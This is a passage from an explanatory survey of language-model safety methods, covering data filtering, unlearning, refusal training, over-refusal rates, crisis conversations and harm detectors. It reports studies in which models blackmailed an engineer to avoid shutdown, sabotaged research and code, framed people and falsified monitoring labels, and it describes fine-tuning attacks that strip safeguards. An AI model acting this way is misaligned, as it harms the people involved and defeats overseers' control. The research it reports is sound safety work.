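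The researchers built a filter that runs a simple test on every document and a more careful one on those the first test flags. For the first test, they had a language model extract suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary on the group's website, reports a list of about 6,000 terms and a training set of over 400 million documents. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. The rest went to a classifier that the team had trained to distinguish worrying biology from ordinary biology. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

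The team then trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. It trained one on unfiltered data. For the second, it used only the word list, removing every document with two or more listed terms, over 8% of the total. For the third, it used this strict filter for most of the training and the two-stage filter for the last 50 billion tokens. In that last phase, the classifier cleared almost half of the documents that the word list had flagged, so the strict filter probably removed a lot of harmless science.

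To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and laboratory methods. The questions test the kind of knowledge someone building a weapon would need, though the answers are not dangerous in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model could not compare the options, and measured the probability it gave each answer separately.

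On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they scored below the unfiltered model, as intended, but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The filtered models showed no measurable loss in everyday reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. However, the team had stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the original test, so filtering had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out.

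The researchers next tried to undo the protection by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier methods had withstood. The team also fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text, as a business might do with its own documents. This quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models any dangerous knowledge.

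Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier safeguards, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands, but they expect good training text to be harder to get. They note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. The protection is weak in subjects where the relevant papers are public and strong in those where an attacker would need experts to write new material.

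Filtering did not help when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract came before the question. A filtered chatbot with web access could look up what it had never learned, although the researchers point out that its user could run the same search. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so the two methods complemented each other. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the passage, every combination of defences failed.

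### Whether filtering works better in larger models

Developers of the largest models need to know whether these results hold at their scale. Anthropic has published one result from its own models, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to chance. As a hypothetical example, if chance were 25% and the unfiltered model scored 55%, the filtered model would lose a third of the 30-point difference and still score 45%.

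In 2026, several teams trained series of smaller models to see how the effect of filtering changes with size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried filtering both whole documents and single tokens. Token filtering can remove two sentences on disease from a page on farming and keep the rest. For the same reduction in medical ability, it did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

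Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For the document-filtered model, the fraction was about 1/30. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on everything else.

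The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model knows at the start, not how much work it takes to teach it. Maiwald and colleagues measured both in protein language models, which train on sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use these models to study and design proteins. When the team removed viral proteins from the training data, the largest of the models tested, with 3 billion parameters, lost the most ability on viral proteins and almost none on others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost ability for less than $80.

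Restoration did take more effort in larger models in that experiment, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite, since their larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. However, Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Nobody can yet predict from these experiments how durable a filter would be in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

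The better filtering works, the more it also hinders legitimate users, because a model that knows no virology is of little use to someone developing a vaccine. Roland and colleagues try to avoid this problem by adding a small removable module to the model for each sensitive subject. During training, text on virology always updates the virology module and only sometimes the rest of the model. The developer can later switch the module on for trusted laboratories and leave it out for everyone else. With four sensitive subjects, one training run replaced five separately filtered ones. Leaving out a module protected about as well as filtering did against fine-tuning on half a million tokens, a far weaker attack than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

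### Specialised knowledge and offensive language

In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues noted that removing training data seemed to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text. Filtering out offensive text can make later safety work harder. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on different proportions of toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic at first, but the toxicity was then easier to remove, with less damage to other abilities. Models trained on more toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly from other features of text, so the later correction could target it more precisely.

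O'Brien and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a series of bad examples could still draw out harmful answers.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results for toxicity and biology differ because of what a model has to learn. The mutations that help a particular virus spread are precise facts found in only a few documents. Rudeness requires no such facts, and a model can learn it from novels, court reports and arguments about football, so removing the worst pages does not remove the ability. This explanation fits the evidence, but they offer it as speculation. The experiments on toxicity and biology used different models, filters and attacks. A fair comparison would filter both kinds of material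 from the same training set.

A related worry is that a model without specialised knowledge of a danger may not recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that a model can easily learn to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, but that toxic text is mostly made of familiar words. Developers therefore have more reason to keep some examples of offensive language in the data and correct the model's behaviour later.

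### Private data and differential privacy

Names, addresses and phone numbers raise a different problem, because the harm comes from the model repeating a particular passage. The most common defence is to remove duplicates from the training data. A page copied across many websites enters the training set many times, which makes the model more likely to memorise it. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found in 2022 that models produced a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Around the same time, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained without duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often. These models also needed fewer training steps to perform equally well.

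Removing duplicates does not remove a phone number that appears on only one page, so developers also search for personal details and delete or mask them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both steps for a recent model but gives no figure for how much either reduced memorisation. Software can recognise the format of a phone number fairly easily but is much less likely to detect that a story about an unnamed nurse in a small town identifies one person.

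Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Imagine training a model twice, on a dataset D and on a dataset D′ that differs from D in a single record, such as one person's letter. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many possible models. A training method M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

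The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where this limit fails. If both are 0, no record has any influence, so the model can learn nothing from the data. With ε = 0.1, including the letter can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, and with ε = 2, about 7.4 times. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which gives very little protection.

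To get this guarantee, developers usually limit how far any one training example can shift the parameters, then add random noise to each update. The noise hides the influence of a single letter, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn rare facts that it should know. Developers must compensate by processing many more examples at each step, which takes more computing. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained this way from scratch with ε of at most 2. By Google's own comparison, it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Few companies would accept that loss for a general chatbot, though a hospital fine-tuning a model on patients' notes might.

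The guarantee covers one record, which may not be the same as one person or one secret. If the same letter appears in five records, the limit for the letter weakens from ε to 5ε, so a strong ε of 2 becomes a nearly useless 10. Private training therefore works best on deduplicated data.

### Unlearning and model editing

Developers often discover a problem only after they have trained the model, and few can afford to start again. Unlearning means further training that is meant to remove knowledge. In its simplest form, it reverses the usual goal. Ordinary training reduces the model's error L in predicting text. Unlearning increases the error on the text to forget while keeping it low on everything else, for instance by minimising

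L(text to keep) − λ × L(text to forget),

where λ sets how strongly the developer pushes for forgetting. If λ is too high, the model loses unrelated abilities as well. A popular alternative, called RMU, leaves the error alone and pushes the model's internal response to the unwanted subject towards random noise.

Model editing is meant to change single facts, such as the name of a company's director. Researchers find the parameters that do most to produce the model's answer and adjust them so that it gives a different one. This suits an outdated fact better than a whole field of knowledge, which is spread over much of the model. Even single facts can survive editing. In 2023, Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal attacked an edited model and recovered the supposedly deleted facts 38% of the time.

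O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid earlier unlearning methods. A common explanation is that these methods leave the knowledge in place and only block access to it, so a little further training removes the block. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing RMU, an unlearning method, took one-thirteenth as many tokens as undoing token filtering.

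Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether the timing was the problem. They filtered medical text out of the training set and then, at every 50th step of pretraining, used some of the removed documents to push the model away from medicine. They counted how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's error on medical articles. The results for their largest model, with about a billion parameters, were:

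| Method | Tokens needed to undo it |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression during pretraining made harmful knowledge about 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with model size. It reduced general ability only slightly, although the model became somewhat worse at biology. Restoring the knowledge still took only two million tokens, roughly the amount of text in a few hundred scientific papers.

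These numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the two teams defined recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs to know facts to answer the questions in *Deep Ignorance*. A claim that a safeguard withstands a certain amount of fine-tuning therefore means little unless it specifies the test used to determine failure.

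### Open-weight models

Weak unlearning can still be useful when a company keeps its model on its own servers, because users cannot fine-tune it unless the company lets them. With an open-weight model, an attacker can fine-tune as often as they like without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

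For models that people can download, filtering the training data is more valuable than almost any other technical measure, because users cannot simply switch the filtering off. Misuse would otherwise take almost no effort, but with filtering it requires some computing power, some skill and a suitable collection of text. That may stop someone acting on impulse, but it will not stop a well-funded group.

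A rival can also cancel the benefit of filtering by releasing an equally capable model that was trained on dangerous biology, because anyone who wants that knowledge will download the rival's model.

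## Training models to refuse harmful requests and respond safely

Developers can change what a language model learns by filtering its training data, and how it uses that knowledge by training it on example answers and ratings. After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it receives, so its most likely response to a request for a threatening letter may be to write one. Developers therefore fine-tune the model to answer most requests, decline some and handle others with care.

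### Learning from examples and ratings

Developers usually begin by collecting good replies to thousands of requests, written by people or, increasingly, by other language models. They then train the model on these replies with next-token prediction, as in pretraining, which makes it more likely to reply in the same way. If the examples include refusals to write malware, the model learns to refuse such requests. But each example contains only one acceptable answer and doesn't show how much worse another would have been.

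Ratings supply that information. The developer has the model write two answers to the same request and asks a person which is better. Tens of thousands of these comparisons train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

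Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well, which researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. The goal is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a request, y is an answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the same model before this stage. The first term is the average score of the new model's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the original model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one would rarely have given. The developer chooses β, which sets the strength of the penalty.

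The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgement. Without the penalty, training tends to produce answers that score well for bad reasons, such as flattery or length, and the language model can lose abilities.

This goal has an exact solution, in which the new model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model answers a harmful request harmfully 10% of the time and safely the other 90%, and the safe answer scores two points more. The harmful share falls to about 1.5% with β = 1 and to 0.2% with β = 0.5. Lowering β further reduces it but never brings it to zero. If raters' mistakes lead the reward model to score the harmful answer two points higher instead, the harmful share rises to about 45% with β = 1.

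Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied both steps to GPT-3 in 2022, using examples and rankings from about 40 contractors. The resulting InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request they were no less toxic than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for something toxic, they were more toxic. The contractors had mostly favored answers that did what the user wanted, so the models became better at following both respectful and toxic instructions. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year, and developers have since put much more emphasis on refusing harmful requests.

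Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* that this training takes a lot of computing and can make a model worse at particular tasks, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Developers have to balance safety examples carefully against other training data. Campbell and colleagues propose small add-on modules instead, each fine-tuned to rewrite one kind of bad answer, such as profanity or social bias. A developer can add or remove a module without retraining the main model.

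### Written principles and safe partial answers

Human ratings are slow to collect, and raters apply their own ideas of what is acceptable. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced many of these ratings with a list of written principles called a constitution. A language model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, and the team fine-tuned it on the improved versions. A model then picked whichever of two answers better fitted a principle, and the team trained the reward model on these choices. A developer using this method can change a rule by editing a sentence and generating new ratings. People still have to write the principles, and the rating model can misapply them.

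OpenAI also trains its models on written rules. It trains its reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they reply, with a method called deliberative alignment. The models learn the safety guidelines and how to apply them to each request. In OpenAI's own tests, these models followed the guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick.

The rules have moved away from flat refusal. Early safety training taught models to either accept or reject a request, which works badly when a worried parent and someone planning harm could use the same words. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous together, a refusal leaves the household at risk. A better answer names the combinations to avoid and the symptoms of exposure, but gives no quantities or method for producing a gas. OpenAI calls its version of this approach safe completion. According to OpenAI's *Helping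 ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the model should refuse the unsafe parts of a request and, where it safely can, respond cautiously to the rest.

A model can also ask what the user is trying to do. Anthropic found in testing that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation than previous models did. The user can then explain their purpose, though the explanation may be false.

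Refusal rate is a poor measure of safety when models can give partial answers, because a model can refuse less often and still be safer if its answers leave out the dangerous part. Developers therefore increasingly report how often a model's responses are harmless, whether or not it refused.

### Refusal and over-refusal in 2026

Developers publish these rates in system cards, reports on how a new model performed in tests. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives results for single requests, with no earlier conversation. When the request broke Anthropic's rules, the model gave a harmless response 97.84% of the time, compared with 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Harmful responses were therefore about three times as common from Mythos Preview. Almost all of the increase came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, to which Mythos Preview gave harmful responses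 more than a quarter of the time, compared with less than a twentieth for Opus 4.6. Results differed little between the seven languages Anthropic tested.

Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6 and 0.41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers need to report refusal rates for both harmless and harmful requests, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect record on harmful ones. Mythos Preview also answered more harmful requests, but these failures were so concentrated in one subject that general leniency is unlikely to explain them.

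Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to single harmful requests at a high rate, and that its rate of refusing harmless requests was among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results on standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5, so safety training does not improve steadily from one model to the next, even at a company that works hard on it.

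Mythos 5 and Fable 5 themselves had got worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a product gives the model before each conversation. It planned to correct the training in later releases. A new system prompt takes effect at once, but this one applies only to Anthropic's own app, claude.ai, so companies that build other products on the same models have to write their own instructions.

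### Conversations with users in distress

Someone in a crisis may never make a request that a model should refuse. They may describe a delusion and ask the model to agree, or ask an ordinary question after an hour of talking about death. Saha and colleagues cite a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. The parents alleged that ChatGPT had validated their son's suicidal thoughts and given him information related to self-harm.

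OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, on 3 October 2025 to respond better in such conversations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for instance by writing ideal answers and rating the model's own. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers for conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, conversations about suicide and self-harm, and conversations in which a user seemed to depend emotionally on the chatbot. It then trained the model to follow the guides. For example, the model should take a frightened user's distress seriously without agreeing that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. OpenAI also gave users better access to crisis lines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take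 breaks.

OpenAI measured the results in three ways. Language models acting as automated graders marked answers in more than 1,000 difficult test conversations of each kind. OpenAI also estimated the change in real conversations, and psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and older ones. The table shows how much the share of undesired answers fell. The figures for automated graders are calculated from the pass rates OpenAI published.

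| Kind of conversation | Automated graders, against August's GPT-5 | Real conversations, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated graders did, perhaps partly because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the graders compared it with the previous GPT-5. The choice of test conversations also matters, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The old model was therefore bound to score poorly (27% on the psychosis and mania test), and any model that made different mistakes could have achieved some of the rise to 92%.

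The estimates for real conversations avoid that problem, but they rely on OpenAI detecting a rare kind of conversation, and its detection misses some cases and wrongly flags others. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 150,000 people in every 100 million users, so even a small failure rate affects many people.

Any two clinicians agreed on whether an answer was good 71–77% of the time. If each had rated half of the answers bad at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time, so their agreement was better than chance but limited. A reward model trained on such judgements learns from inconsistent labels, and further training cannot settle questions on which the experts disagree.

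Most other scores in the addendum also rose, including those for harassment and sexual content. On a test of short factual questions, the share of false answers rose from 49% to 52%, which may be a small side effect of the update. Neither document gives an over-refusal rate, so readers cannot tell how many people were referred to a crisis line instead of getting an answer when they were only sad or writing a novel.

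Long conversations are harder to handle safely, because each message may look harmless without the earlier ones. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. In May 2026 it announced further training on warning signs that build up gradually. It had also begun to keep short notes, called safety summaries, so that the model could consider serious concerns from earlier chats. In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for threats to other people. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. In the second case, most responses would still be unsafe.

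OpenAI checked for one side effect in everyday chats and found that users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A mistaken note about someone's state of mind could affect later conversations.

All of these results come from OpenAI or clinicians it recruited, and they cover only OpenAI's products. Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, have done much worse in tests by outsiders. Saha and colleagues cite research in which simulated teenagers told such chatbots about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use. The chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of cases and directed the teenager to relevant help in only 10%. A companion product may run on a capable model with ordinary safety training but instruct it to stay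 in character and keep the conversation going. The test cannot separate the effects of the model and its training from those of the instructions.

OpenAI's figures cover only the model's answers, not how those answers affected users. A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, published in March 2025, measured users' wellbeing but did not test these updates. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT over four weeks and reported on their loneliness, their social life and their dependence on the chatbot. Those who used it for longer each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent. Because participants chose how long to use it, the trial does not establish that heavy use was the cause.

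The same month, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had fine-tuned on therapy conversations written by experts. They offered it to about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in. After four weeks, the symptoms of those offered Therabot had improved more than those of the rest, who were on a waiting list. The result is encouraging for carefully supervised chatbots, but a waiting list is a weak comparison. To measure what the fine-tuning added, the researchers would have had to give the other half an ordinary chatbot.

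### How far safety training carries over to new situations

Developers cannot write a training example for every situation, so they rely on the model to apply its training to new cases, which it often fails to do. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an engineer was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude and other models sometimes tried to blackmail him.

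In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4 models misbehaved because nearly all of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. The models had learned how to answer a person but not how to behave when they could send emails and run programs themselves. In unfamiliar situations, they fell back on patterns from pretraining, which included many stories about dangerous AI. Models misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

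The team then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often each version misbehaved, averaged over three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
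| The same method with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who faced dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training on the examples in the second row achieved little, even though every example showed an AI resisting almost the same temptation as in the tests. Answers that explained why the temptation was wrong worked much better. The advice in the last row worked just as well with a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the model in those examples was only talking to someone and had no power to act. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and when the team left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour rose back to 19%.

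An earlier attempt in the same study illustrates the risk of using ratings without checking them in a new setting. The team selected examples by the score of the reward model that Anthropic then used, and the results were worse than the 15% in the table. Kutasov and colleagues think that this model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such scenarios.

Training on dilemmas that resembled the tests lowered the test scores for misbehaviour but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. A developer who relied on the original tests would have believed that the problem was nearly solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, showed a similar pattern. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. In contrast,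 the model trained on advice did best in the broader audit as well.

In one experiment, fine-tuning on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of training on the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour, and the models improved further during it. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises produced a small further gain, even though the exercises did not require using the tools. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on small and medium-sized models and warn that their tests may miss some scenarios.

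Some evidence suggests that narrower fixes can also work beyond the settings they were developed in. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that bypass refusals. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had good public tests, which gave the agents clear targets. Anthropic adds that the audits only approximate real use and that nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks, which commercial models go through.

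Later evidence is less encouraging. In July 2026, two months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. The team works closely with the models, and although its judgement comes without a success rate, it does not contradict the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over well and some hardly at all, and they do not fully understand why. Until someone does, developers can find out how a model behaves in a new situation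 only by testing it there.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to handle. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe refusal training as brittle. Determined users can still obtain content that a model normally refuses to give, which is one reason developers also put separate filters around their models.

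## Using harm detectors to block, select and steer text

Refusal training relies on the language model itself to refuse harmful requests. A harm detector adds a second check by scoring the user's request, the model's answer or both. For the score to have any effect, someone must set the threshold at which the product acts and choose what it does then.

### Training a detector and choosing a threshold

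Developers usually train a detector on text that people have already rated. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, fine-tuned a small language model on public comments that several people had judged. In a standard version of this training, the detector minimises

−[y × ln(s) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − s)],

where y is the share of raters who called the comment toxic and s is the detector's score. The sum is smallest when s equals y, so the detector learns to estimate how many people would object. It does not learn how bad the text is. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat.

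Rated examples are scarce for dangers such as chemical weapons, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from written rules, much as Anthropic had done for refusal training. The rules list what is forbidden, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals, and what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model wrote requests and answers for every category, and the team paraphrased and translated them for variety. They fine-tuned language models as classifiers on these examples and on harmless requests collected from contractors. The list of allowed subjects was essential for limiting over-refusal. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples.

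The developer must then choose a threshold, the score above which the product acts. A low threshold catches more harmful text and also stops more harmless text. If the scores are accurate probabilities, one can work out the best threshold from the costs of the two errors. Call the cost of stopping a harmless text F and the cost of missing a harmful one M. Acting on a text with score s has an expected cost of (1 − s) × F, and letting it through has an expected cost of s × M. Acting is better when

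s > F / (F + M).

The threshold is 50% if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad.

Nobody can quantify these downsides exactly, so developers often decide how many alarms they can tolerate instead. In most of its comparisons, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds so that a detector would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with real users.

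### Why most alarms can be false

The invented chatbot again has 10 million conversations, 1 in 10,000 of them harmful. Its detector still catches 90% of the harmful ones but now wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 900 | 49,995 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,949,005 |

The detector raises 50,895 alarms, and 900 of them are right, which is under 2%. In general, if a share p of conversations is harmful and the detector flags a share r of those and a share f of the others, the share of alarms that are right is

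r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

Researchers call this share precision, and they call r recall. Catching all 1,000 harmful conversations would still leave precision just under 2%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% instead would raise precision to 15%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

This problem often doesn't show up in tests, because a far larger share of the text in them is harmful than in real use. In a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, the same detector would flag 900 correctly and five wrongly, so its precision would be over 99%.

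The company could have people check every alarm, but at two minutes each that would take about 1,700 hours. It could also pass the flagged conversations to a second, more careful detector. If the second detector keeps 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and only 1% of the harmless ones, 810 correct alarms and about 500 false ones remain. Precision rises to 62%, but the number of missed cases also rises, from 100 to 190. As with any layered safeguards, this assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes.

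### Blocking, warning and choosing between drafts

Blocking is the simplest response when a detector flags an answer, but chatbots display their answers while still writing them, so the detector has to recognise harm early, before the user has read it. Sharma and colleagues trained their output detector to estimate, after every token, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. The product stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes the threshold. In the team's first trial, a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the detector had flagged the answer.

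A warning leaves the text in place and lets the reader decide. A false warning briefly distracts the reader but doesn't withhold an answer, so a developer can set a lower threshold for warning than for blocking. But if only 2% of warnings are right, readers may learn to ignore them, and a warning doesn't stop someone who wants the harmful text.

The product can also have the model write several drafts and show the one with the lowest harm score. If each draft has an independent chance q of being harmful and the detector makes no mistakes, the chance that all K drafts are harmful is q^K. With four drafts, that is 1 in 10,000 if q is 10%, but 66% if q is 90%. Selection therefore works best when the model rarely writes harmful text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that even ten drafts did little after a toxic prompt,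 because their model, GPT-2, rarely wrote a harmless continuation. Selection also costs more, since the company pays for several answers and shows one.

### Rewriting a bad answer

A detector that recognises the kind of harm in an answer can send it to a module that rewrites answers with that kind of harm. Campbell and colleagues proposed separate rewriting modules for profanity, social bias and other harms, and trained a router to choose between them. The router's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was over 80%. A router built on a model with 2 billion parameters generally did better than larger models that were only given instructions, and it did better than one with 12 billion parameters most of the time.

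These results are less impressive than they look. The labels treated as correct came from another harm detector, so the score measures agreement with that detector. Language models judged the rewritten answers for one kind of harm at a time and could overlook whether an answer still addressed the question. They rated rewrites by the underlying models, without the special training, about as highly. The router picks a single module, so an answer that is both violent and prejudiced may be corrected for only one of those harms.

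### Steering each word

Steering intervenes before there is a complete draft. At each step, the language model gives every possible next word a probability p(w), and the detector estimates the probability s(w) that the text will be safe if it continues with that word. The product then draws the next word from

p′(w) = p(w) × s(w)^α / Z,

where α is a power chosen by the developer and Z is the sum of p(w) × s(w)^α over all words, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

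Suppose two candidate words have model probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and safety scores of 0.2 and 0.9. With the safety scores raised to the power 1, multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.12 and 0.36. Dividing these by their sum, 0.48, gives new probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, so the word that was less likely is now the more likely one. At power 2, the probabilities become about 0.07 and 0.93. At power 0, the detector has no influence.

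Raising the safety scores to a higher power also magnifies their errors. Suppose a detector wrongly gives a harmless dialect word a score of 0.5 and its standard equivalent 0.9. At power 1, the odds of the dialect word against the standard one fall to 56% of what they were. At power 4, they fall to about 10%. Because this happens at every such choice, the text gradually loses more of the dialect.

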